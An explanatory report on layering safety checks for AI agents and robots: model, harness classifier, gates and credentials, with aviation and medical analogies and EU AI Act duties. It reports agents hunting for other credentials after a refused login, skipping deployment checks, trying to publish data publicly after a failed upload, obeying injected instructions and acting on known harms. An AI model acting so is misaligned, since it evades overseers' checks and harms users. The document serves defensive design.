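| Model and harness | The same attempts with automatic review | 0% and 5.83% succeeded | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic |
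| Model | Injections against Opus 4.7, one attempt and 100 | About 0.1% and 5–6% succeeded | Anthropic, on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Model | 100 simulated hacking challenges | From 0% to 60% of runs attacked an outsider | Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI |
| Model, no outer limit | Harmful instruction from a deceived user | 24 of 25 runs complied | Anthropic |
| Outer boundary | Planted attacks, without and with network isolation | 57.1% and 0.8% succeeded | Zhu and colleagues |
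| Outer boundary | Hacking exercises with internet access left open by mistake | Four incidents in seven runs, no rate | Anthropic |

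## What each layer can know about an action

Auto mode did badly in Ji and colleagues' test partly because the users' requests barely distinguished permitted targets from forbidden ones. Reading the commands more carefully wouldn't have helped, because a command to delete a branch looks the same whether or not the user wanted that branch deleted. A check can use only the information it receives, and the checks that are hardest to bypass usually receive the least information.

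### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) addressed a similar problem in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asking which jobs a computer network should do itself and which it should leave to the programs that use it. They argued that some functions can "completely and correctly" be carried out only with the knowledge of the program at each end. A partial version in the network may save time, but it can't replace the complete one.

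"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The disk may return bad data, a program may garble the file in memory, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these threats. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's. With that check in place, a more reliable network reduces retries but doesn't make the result any more correct.

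Programmers at MIT learned this when a faulty gateway corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. They had assumed that files would arrive intact because their network checked data on every hop between gateways. But the gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. The owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

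The safety of a deletion depends largely on whether the user wanted it, so even a reliable server can't complete the check if it receives only the request. A company that treats the server's approval as proof that the deletion was right makes the same mistake as the MIT programmers.

Checks at the lower levels are still more than a convenience, because a partial check that limits the loss is worth more when the action can't be retried. A program that finds a bad copy of a file can send the file again, but an agent that deletes the wrong branch may have nothing left to copy.

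The file example also assumes that the program at each end is trying to get the file across. That assumption fails for an agent that has misread its task or followed a hidden instruction. Saltzer and colleagues consider misbehaving programs when they discuss encryption. They write that programs should encrypt their own messages, but that the network may also need to encrypt all traffic so that a misbehaving program can't leak information. These are different requirements, and neither mechanism meets both. A gate on an agent serves the second kind of requirement, protection against a misbehaving program. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors later stressed trust as a criterion for deciding where a function should go.

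Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule", and warn that designers have to identify the ends with care. In an agent, the end is the user, who knows what "old branches" means. The model has the most context of any layer, but it can only infer that meaning from the user's words.

### What each layer receives about a deletion

| Layer | What it receives | What it can't determine |
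|---|---|---|
| Model | The request, the system prompt, everything it has read, its own earlier reasoning | What the user left unsaid, or reliably whether text in a file is an order to obey |
| Reviewer in the harness (auto mode) | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls, some facts about the repository | What the agent read, or why it chose these branches |
| Gate (a proxy on the agent's connection) | The operation, the branch name, the session, the team's written policy | What the user asked for |
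| Credential system (on the server) | The account, its permissions, the branch's current state | Whether a person or an agent is acting, if they share a login |

Layers lower in the table have less information about what the deletion means, but they are also exposed to less text that an attacker or a mistaken agent could use to influence the decision. A hidden instruction in a file can't change an account's permissions, even though it can change the actions a model attempts.

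The lack of context also makes investigations harder. Anthropic points out that after a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, even though this adds a delay.

### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

Auto mode's classifier often gets the user's permission wrong, even though it has the user's own words. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

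In one example, the user asked the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The user had said nothing about overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated a user's approval of one action as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic describes the classifier as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking that the consent covers everything the action could affect. Changes to the classifier's instructions haven't solved this without unacceptable trade-offs.

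The evidence is thin, since Anthropic's set of real overeager actions contained only about nine misses. But it fits Ji and colleagues' finding that auto mode was worst at catching the deletion of a single wrong object, where the command looks ordinary and the only doubt is whether the permission covers that object. If that is the usual failure, teaching the reviewer more about dangerous commands won't help much.

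Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for because it couldn't see the request. Anthropic chose to show it the user's messages and the tool calls. When it also saw everything else, including the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, it did worse on the overeager actions.

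The reviewer with the most context did not perform best. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favourably. That is plausible, but Anthropic gives no miss rates for the alternatives, and with 52 cases the differences could be partly due to chance.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier loses some evidence, because a model sometimes writes down a bad intention before taking steps that look harmless. Anthropic treats monitoring the reasoning as a separate, complementary check that can catch such cases, while the classifier can catch a model that conceals its reasons but takes a forbidden action.

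### Harm spread over several steps

Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Opening a configuration file is ordinary work for a coding agent, so a check has to connect the series of searches to the refused login to detect that the agent was trying to get access nobody had granted.

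Auto mode's classifier connects some of an agent's steps. It evaluates a chain of joined commands as one action, and a script by what it does. But auto mode lets an agent read and search files with its built-in tools without review, so part of a search for credentials may never reach the classifier. Its first chance to block the agent may come when the agent tries to use a token it has found. A gate that evaluates each call separately has even less information, because its input contains no earlier steps.

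The steps can also happen in different sessions. Agents increasingly keep notes and memory files between sessions, and Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in one of these is loaded again every time the agent starts. The agent may have read the web page or document it came from weeks earlier.

Information about origin also disappears when one agent delegates to another, because the main agent's instruction then looks like the user's. Auto mode checks the handover for this reason. When the subagent reports back, the main agent may trust its summary more than a raw web page, even if the summary repeats an instruction from that page. Anthropic calls this trust escalation. Using a subagent to read untrusted material can protect the main agent, but only if the main agent doesn't treat the report as more reliable than its source.

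### Bleach, water and the limits of a force sensor

Industrial robot arms are a good test of how much a low-level limit can do without context, because their safety controls can cap speed and force very reliably. The caps are the same whether the arm is carrying a cup of water or a cup of bleach.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) includes a test in which a user asks a robot to pour two containers, one labelled ammonia and the other bleach, into the same cup. Mixing them produces toxic gas. The arm could pour slowly and gently without touching anything it shouldn't, so limits on speed, force or position would not stop it. In another test, the user asks the robot to put a can of compressed air on a burner. Some part of the system has to read the label and understand what it means to recognize the danger.

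Google DeepMind divides the work accordingly for its Gemini Robotics models. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. Semantic safety concerns what an action means, such as whether a child near an electrical outlet is in danger. The *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends connecting the model that produces the movements to a reasoning model that handles semantic safety and to hardware-specific controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force.

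A series of benchmarks called ASIMOV measures how well the reasoning model does its part. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues built the first from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested leading models of the time on the second version, which uses text, images and video (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025).

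The models were much better at recognizing danger in general than at judging what a particular robot could safely handle. On average, the three best models named the likely injury in a written scene 92.3 percent of the time. They were worse at predicting how an action would affect that risk, with a top score of about 74 percent. They also did worse on video than on text, by 40 points for GPT-5. The hardest test gave a model a robot's physical limits, such as a 10-kilogram limit for each arm, and asked it to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Even the best model broke the limits in 38.6 percent of cases, and the worst did so in 75 percent.

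Newer models score far better. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives these figures from Google's comparison of July 2026:

| Model | Follows physical safety instructions | Detects people within one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

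The oldest model in the table was only about three months old. When it came out, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) called it Google's safest robotics model yet and reported that Google's robotics models perceived injury risks better than Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6 percent in text and 10 percent in video. Even the safest model in a family can fail to follow more than half of the physical safety instructions in a test.

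Hansen and Xu report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that the new model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and lets it resume only once the area is clear. This is useful, but the detector is wrong in 7 percent of test cases, so it isn't a substitute for a safety-rated sensor, and Google doesn't present it as one. Google described the same feature in an earlier generation as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare and transport.

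Google also introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The launch post gives no scores for it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the benchmark covers payload and reach limits but not faults that occur at a set moment or disturbances while the robot is moving, where a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one.

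### Knowing a fact and using it

A model can have the relevant knowledge about an action and still fail to apply it. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes a robot that was controlled by a general-purpose model and asked to do hazardous things, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The robot attempted the hazardous task in all 15 trials. It completed four, and failed the other 11 only because the arm was clumsy. When asked directly in a separate check, the model named the harm and who was at risk in every answer.

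This may be because the model was focused on controlling the arm. In the trial logs, 95 percent of the 464 calls to the model mentioned grasping and 0.6 percent mentioned the harm. There were only fifteen trials, but Mythos 5 behaved similarly in AISI's tests, where it often said an attack would be harmful and carried it out anyway. A second check can therefore add protection without any extra information, by asking about safety at the right moment.

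The upper layer can also lack a fact that a lower one could easily supply. In all seven unsafe test runs in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the first contact involved the back of the gripper's right finger. That part sits 12 millimetres below the fingertip when the gripper points straight down. The agent's tools reported only the tip's position, so the agent could not work out how close the rest of the finger was. In one run, the finger touched the table while the tip was still 20 millimetres above it. A contact sensor would have registered the contact at once, with no understanding of the task.

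The upper layers have more information about an action's purpose, but the lower ones often have better measurements. Gat's controller worked because it read the sensors directly. Likewise, a code server has the current state of a branch, while the agent may have an old list. Bensalem and colleagues similarly tie each safety check to the stage at which the facts it needs become available.

### Giving a gate more context

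If gates fail for lack of context, one remedy is to supply it. RoboGuard does this for robots controlled by a language model. Bensalem and colleagues describe it as using information about the robot's surroundings to turn safety rules into temporal logic constraints on particular actions. For their care robot, a general rule against interrupting clinical procedures might become "never enter room 15" once the robot's map showed a procedure there.

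A constraint like that is attractive because software can check it exactly, although working out which constraint applies took an understanding of the scene. But the constraint depends on the map being right, so if the robot fails to notice the procedure, the check will enforce the wrong rule. Bensalem and colleagues also object that such systems don't independently determine whether the robot should be operating at all in current conditions.

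In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead let a model make the decision based on the current scene. Before the robot starts a task, before each action, and again before it opens its gripper or pours, a fast decision model receives the current camera images, the robot's state and a short history. It returns a safety score between 0 and 1, and the harness blocks the step if the score is too low. These checks are probabilistic reviewers that run in the harness, though the team calls them gates.

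The team tested the system on 92 simulated tasks, three times each. In one task, the robot has to move a cup past a laptop without carrying liquid over it. In another, the user asks the robot to move a hot pan, then asks it to put the pan in their hands.

| Planner | Harmful runs without LEASH | With it | Safe successes without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
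| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

For the first two planners, the checks added less than 2 percent to the average running time. On a physical robot, four of five models caused no harm with LEASH, but each made only 13 runs, so the true harm rate for each could be as high as about 20 percent.

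These improvements are large, and they came without the loss of useful work that a stricter gate usually causes. The gates aren't responsible for all of the improvement, because LEASH also gives the planner the written safety policy that the gates apply, and the planner refused about half of the unsafe goals itself. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the gates separately from the planner's use of the policy, and they designed both the defence and the benchmark.

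A more capable reviewer also takes longer. When the team used GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, to review GPT-6 Astra's actions, safe successes rose to 88.4 percent with no harmful runs. But each review took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more reviews, so they chose a faster, less capable reviewer. During a long movement, even the faster reviewer checks only two kinds of operation and doesn't monitor other hazards.

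The extra context also gives an attacker more ways to interfere. Some test scenes contain a note or a tablet screen with a planted instruction, and one of these instructions led GPT-6.1 Sol to pick up a knife instead of a bottle of ketchup. The decision model looks at the same scene, so someone who can place a note in front of the robot can try to influence both the planner and the gate. A note can't influence a force limit, which doesn't process text.

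A stricter approach is to let a gate use outside facts only when it can establish them reliably. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tested rules that use physical measurements to check whether a simulated rover's actions had their intended effects. The rules can return yes, no or undecided. Their yes and no results were wrong 0.26 percent of the time, but they returned one of these for only 41 percent of removals and 68 percent of pick-ups. Placements were often undecided because the destination was out of the camera's view. An undecided result doesn't reduce safety, but the rover has to stop and look again.

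Designers of software gates face the same choice about where to get their facts. After the leak through an approved address, Anthropic needed to check whether a request belonged to the user's session. It put the check inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. This gave the check the missing information, but also put it closer to the code it was supposed to control, where a compromised agent has the best chance of interfering with it.

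A gate can more safely rely on facts it looks up itself than on facts the agent supplies. In the branch case, the server could check whether each branch's work is already part of the main version and when somebody last changed it. A rule based on these checks could stop most deletions that would lose work, without depending on the agent's account of what it is doing. The rule would be longer and harder to verify than a flat ban, though still short enough for a person to read. It would also let the agent delete a finished branch that the user wanted to keep, because the repository has no record of that wish.

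## What happens when layers disagree

Layers with different information will sometimes reach different verdicts on the same action. In the branch cleanup, the model may propose a deletion, the reviewing classifier may treat it as approved, and the server may refuse it. Somebody has to decide beforehand which verdict takes effect and what the agent should do afterwards. Engineers who build aircraft and robots face the same decision. Many use a design that Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

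### A simple controller behind a complex one

Sha (2008) wanted to use components safely even when nobody can verify them. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more painkiller after surgery. An overdose could be lethal and no engineer can verify a patient's behavior, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

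The same paper explains the method with two sorting programs. A team has proved the slow one correct, but the fast one is too complicated to verify. The team runs the fast one first, in its own virtual machine. A small verified component lets it reorder the items on a list but not add, change or remove any. The component then checks that the result is in order, which is much less work than sorting. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is correct either way.

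Moving machines are harder, because software often can't determine whether a single command from a complex controller is correct. But it can sometimes predict what state the command would leave the machine in, and Sha's Simplex architecture relies on that. A complex controller normally drives the machine, and a monitor checks each command before it takes effect. If a simple, verified controller could still recover from the predicted state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the result as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. In Brooks's robot, by contrast, the upper layers could suppress the lower ones.

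Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Boeing wrote a sophisticated normal controller and based the secondary one on 747 control laws that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Engineers don't have to verify the complex controller, which makes the design attractive for anything a language model runs. They still have to verify that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one or the switching software, and that the simple controller runs on time and works despite every fault they have planned for.

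### Taking over in time

Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a person. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

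A system like this has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues point out that no controller can save a car that is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. The monitor therefore has to check whether the car can still stop, which depends on its speed as well as its position.

Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second (v). Its brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond (t) and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second (a). It needs

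v × t + v² / (2a) = 2 × 0.1 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres

to stop. The simple controller here only has to apply the brakes, and the monitor has to hand over to it before the gap to the nearest obstacle falls to 1.2 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers another 0.2 metres between checks, so the handover has to come at about 1.4 metres:

```
every 0.1 seconds:
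    if (gap - 0.2 m) is more than 1.2 m:   obey the planner
    otherwise:                             brake
```

On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop. If an engineer sets the monitor for the wet floor, the robot stops a metre too early on a dry one. Adding even half a metre as a safety margin means the robot can move at only about 1.5 metres per second when it is 1.2 metres from something, a quarter slower than before. In a warehouse full of shelves and people, that slows it for most of its working day.

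In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) show why engineers add margins anyway. Their delivery robot had to stay within a metre of its path. They made the main controller steer the wrong way, and the monitor had to switch to a verified backup in time. In 4,000 runs simulated with the equations from their proof, a monitor that looked 0.05 seconds ahead always kept the robot within the limit. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by 5 to 11 metres, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. When the monitor looked half a second ahead, there were 3 violations in 129 takeovers, and at three quarters of a second there were none. The further ahead the monitor looks, the sooner it interrupts the main controller.

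Better backups can recover a little of that lost freedom without weakening the limit. In simulation, a monitor that could choose between two backup controllers let the robot drift an average of 44 centimetres before taking over, compared with 39 or 41 when it had only one.

The engineer also has to decide when the complex controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, the machine may switch back and forth between controllers at the edge of the limit, which wears out its parts. A latched design leaves the backup in control until the machine meets a separate condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

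People may switch a safeguard off if it takes over too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off, much as many Claude Code users have switched off its prompts. Auto GCAS's designers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third. They also had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from those flights that a takeover wouldn't be a nuisance if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

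### Therac-25, Tempe and the 737 MAX

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Earlier models used software mainly for convenience. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, software controlled the Therac-25 completely, and the design left out many of the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous operations.

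Leveson and Turner explain that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. People might have credited the software with some of the safety that the interlocks provided. The reverse was true of OpenAI's sandbox, which had seemed secure partly because earlier models gave up quickly. In both cases, the only way to find out which layer was preventing harm was to change one of them.

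Fixing each software error as it was found didn't make the Therac-25 safe. In 1987 the manufacturer announced changes that included a separate hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as an independent protection against many kinds of fault. The case gives a company reason to hesitate before removing a gate that hardly ever refuses anything.

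On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Engineers had switched off a lower layer because it might interfere with the new one. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which at 45 miles an hour is more than 100 metres away. A car at that speed can stop in about 50 metres if it brakes hard after a one-second delay. But the system never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

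The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that Uber disabled both while its system was driving, because Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Uber's system didn't do the same job. To avoid needless violent manoeuvres, its engineers had built in a step that suppressed action, and the design ruled out emergency braking to soften a crash once it was unavoidable. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat, who had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

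The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy by disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available again while its own system was driving, which shows that the two systems could work together once engineers had dealt with the conflict.

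The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a counterexample to the rule that the lower layer should always override the one above it. Boeing gave the aircraft an automatic function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 20 degrees. The pilots brought the nose back up more than twenty times, but MCAS kept pushing it down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. Another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

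MCAS was simple and worked as Boeing had designed it, but it relied on a single sensor and had no limit on how often it could act. Pilots could cut power to the system that moved the tail, as the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had done before landing safely. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required Boeing to compare both sensors, to let MCAS act only once for each high reading, and to keep its push weak enough for pilots to overcome with the control column.

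Auto GCAS also takes control from pilots, but its requirements already included protections of this kind. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and the system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed.

### After a refusal

MCAS and Auto GCAS can move an aircraft by themselves, whereas a software gate usually only blocks a request. The agent that made the request keeps running, so designers have to plan for what it tries next.

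In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, along with the classifier's reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In the branch case, the agent might delete only the branches on the user's machine, or ask which ones the user meant. Anthropic chose this over halting so that a false alarm leads to one retry instead of ending a long task. Refusals are common enough for this to matter. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto since mid-May had included at least one.

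After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking a person for approval. If it is running as an unattended script, it ends the process instead.

The limits exist because an agent may treat a block as an obstacle to finishing the task. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that and asked the user what to do.

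The failed upload was an ordinary fault, not a refusal, but the two look much the same to the model because each arrives as text saying that a tool call didn't work. Users want the model to look for another way when a server is down, but not when the call was blocked on purpose. Stating the reason helps the model tell the two apart. It also gives a determined agent some information about what the check blocks, so a message such as "deleting branches on the server needs the user's approval" is better than a full account of how the classifier reached its verdict.

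Persistence is most dangerous when the check is probabilistic. Suppose a classifier misses 17 percent of dangerous requests, and each new version of a request has an independent chance of getting through. An agent that keeps pursuing the same result would succeed within three attempts 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43), and within twenty attempts, spread through a long session, about 98 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises a danger once will probably recognise it again. A model that follows the instruction also won't keep trying. Even so, based on these figures, the limit of three in a row probably improves safety much more than the limit of twenty.

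A server rule against deleting the release branch blocks the twentieth request just as it blocked the first. An agent can get past it only by finding a bypass, and repeated refusals are a useful warning that the agent may be looking for one. A harness could respond with something like the latch in Auto GCAS. After one refused deletion, it could withhold every tool that deletes things until the user replies.

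### Safe states for software

Engineers have to find a safe fallback behavior for each system before they can build its backup controller. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup controller may fly it in safe circles. Hobbs and colleagues describe spacecraft that retreat to a safe orbit.

Stopping is often safe for a software agent too. When the logging service failed during Microsoft's checks on a virtual machine, the agent could have stopped without harm, because it hadn't shut anything down yet. But suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It has switched half of the company's programs to the new one when a gate refuses its next command. If it stops now, some programs will write to the old database and some to the new, and the two databases will differ more with every order. Stopping partway through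 a payment can also cause problems, for instance if the customer has paid but the shop hasn't recorded the order. Trying again might then charge the customer twice.

NVIDIA recommends that when a control is missing or outdated, the system should switch to a pre-approved safer state. For physical systems and those that must stay available, it says this may mean continuing to operate under control instead of stopping abruptly. For the database, it could mean letting customers read their records but refusing all changes until somebody has sorted out the two copies.

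Programmers have long had ways to avoid the halfway state. A database can treat a group of changes as a single transaction, so that all of them take effect or none do. A payment request can carry a unique identifier, which lets the payment service recognise a repeat and charge only once. Neither method covers a job that runs for hours across several companies' systems, and no software can take back an email after it has been sent.

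For longer jobs, a team could apply Sha's switching rule and let the agent continue as long as a simple, tested procedure could still restore the old system. In the database move, copying records passes that test because the originals are still there. Deleting the originals fails it, so that step corresponds to the 1.2-metre line in front of the robot. The gate should therefore apply its strictest check just before the deletion, when a refusal would leave both copies intact. The branch cleanup would also pass the test if the server kept deleted branches for a month.

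No formula can predict what it takes to bring a database to a safe stop, so the team has to rehearse the recovery on a copy. The recovery must not depend on the agent, which may be what failed, so ordinary software should run it with its own credential. The gate also has to allow the recovery, since a gate that blocks all deletions could stop it from removing half-copied records.

Auto mode's rule of ending an unattended run after repeated refusals therefore looks riskier. Ending the run does no harm if the agent was only reading files, but it leaves a migration unfinished if the agent was in the middle of one. A company that runs agents overnight needs a recovery procedure that starts when the agent's process ends.

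### Rules for settling a conflict

Designers choose among a few rules, and often combine them.

| Rule | Works well for | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest layer wins | Fixed limits that don't depend on what the user wants | The lowest layer has bad data or a bad policy |
| Any layer may veto | Actions that nobody needs urgently | Stopping does harm, or false alarms pile up |
| Warning signals may only reduce authority | Uncertain evidence, such as anomaly scores | A false warning leaves the agent unable to finish or repair its work |
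| A person decides | Doubts about what the user meant | The person is absent, inattentive or short of time |

The lowest-layer rule and the veto give the same result when layers can only refuse, because an action then takes effect only if every layer allows it. Ranking the layers matters when one can act for itself, as MCAS could, or approve something that another has refused. Most gates on agents can do neither, so the 737 MAX is a poor argument against them and a better one for caution about automatic repairs. A system that reverses a migration whenever one health check fails would be acting on a single reading, as MCAS did, and could do so over the objections of the engineer watching it.

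For robots, Bensalem and colleagues propose a rule much like NVIDIA's on warning signals. They split a robot's authority into how independently it may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, the operational layer can tighten any of these without stopping the robot. Similarly, an AI agent could lose permission to delete but keep permission to read and to report what it has done.

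The designer also has to decide whose authority a warning should reduce. If the sensors behind an automatic safety function disagree, the function itself may be wrong, so the revised MCAS switches itself off and leaves the flying to the pilots. A software gate that loses contact with its policy server should usually refuse the agent's requests instead, because the agent is less trustworthy than a trained pilot and most of its work can wait.

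Two safety functions can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and so may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. A single system that accounts for both limits could look for a manoeuvre that stays within them, but it costs more and takes longer to build. In software, a privacy rule may require an agent to delete a customer's data while a rule about legal records forbids it. If neither rule mentions the other, the agent will keep refusing until somebody ranks the rules.

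Nearly every design turns to a person in the end. A person can say what "old branches" meant, which no lower layer can determine. But the student in the F-16 was unconscious, the operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, and the hired testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. When Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three refusals, it leaves the hardest cases to human review, which did worse in that test. This may still be sensible, because the user has information that the classifier lacks and may pay more attention to a rare question after several refusals than to the fiftieth routine prompt of the day. Anthropic's study didn't test prompts that follow repeated refusals.

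## Who answers for each layer in law and contract

Somebody has to repair the loss from a deletion, whichever layer should have stopped it. In the branch cleanup, five parties might own a layer: the developer that trained the model, the company that wrote the harness, the service that hosts the code, the organisation that deployed the agent, and the programmer who typed the request. One company can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does by supplying both the model and the harness for Claude Code.

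The European Union has detailed rules on how duties divide among such parties, but they go by commercial role, not by technical layer.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems, and no category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains such a model and also counts as a system, so both sets of rules apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the model and the system are therefore regulated separately, with a different company responsible for each.

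The model developer's main duty is to provide information. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires it to tell companies that build on its model enough about the model's capabilities and limitations for them to meet their own duties. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model belongs to the most capable class, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. Developers of models in that class must also manage risks, including those from the model's use in agents.

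No article deals specifically with the harness, but it is normally part of the system, so responsibility for it falls to the system's "provider", the company that markets the system under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the "deployer". According to VDE, a German engineering association, the definition of deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

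Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A harness maker that doesn't get the information it needs from a model developer can now complain through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

### High-risk uses and the new dates

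Most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones, and an agent's risk class depends on what people use it for. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarises meetings is not.

These duties haven't started yet. Those for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market by then stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and it isn't clear how that will work for a harness that changes every week. Robots will follow a separate route because the amendments took machinery out of most of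 the Act. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

Once the duties apply, the system's provider will have the most to do, including risk management and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. They must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

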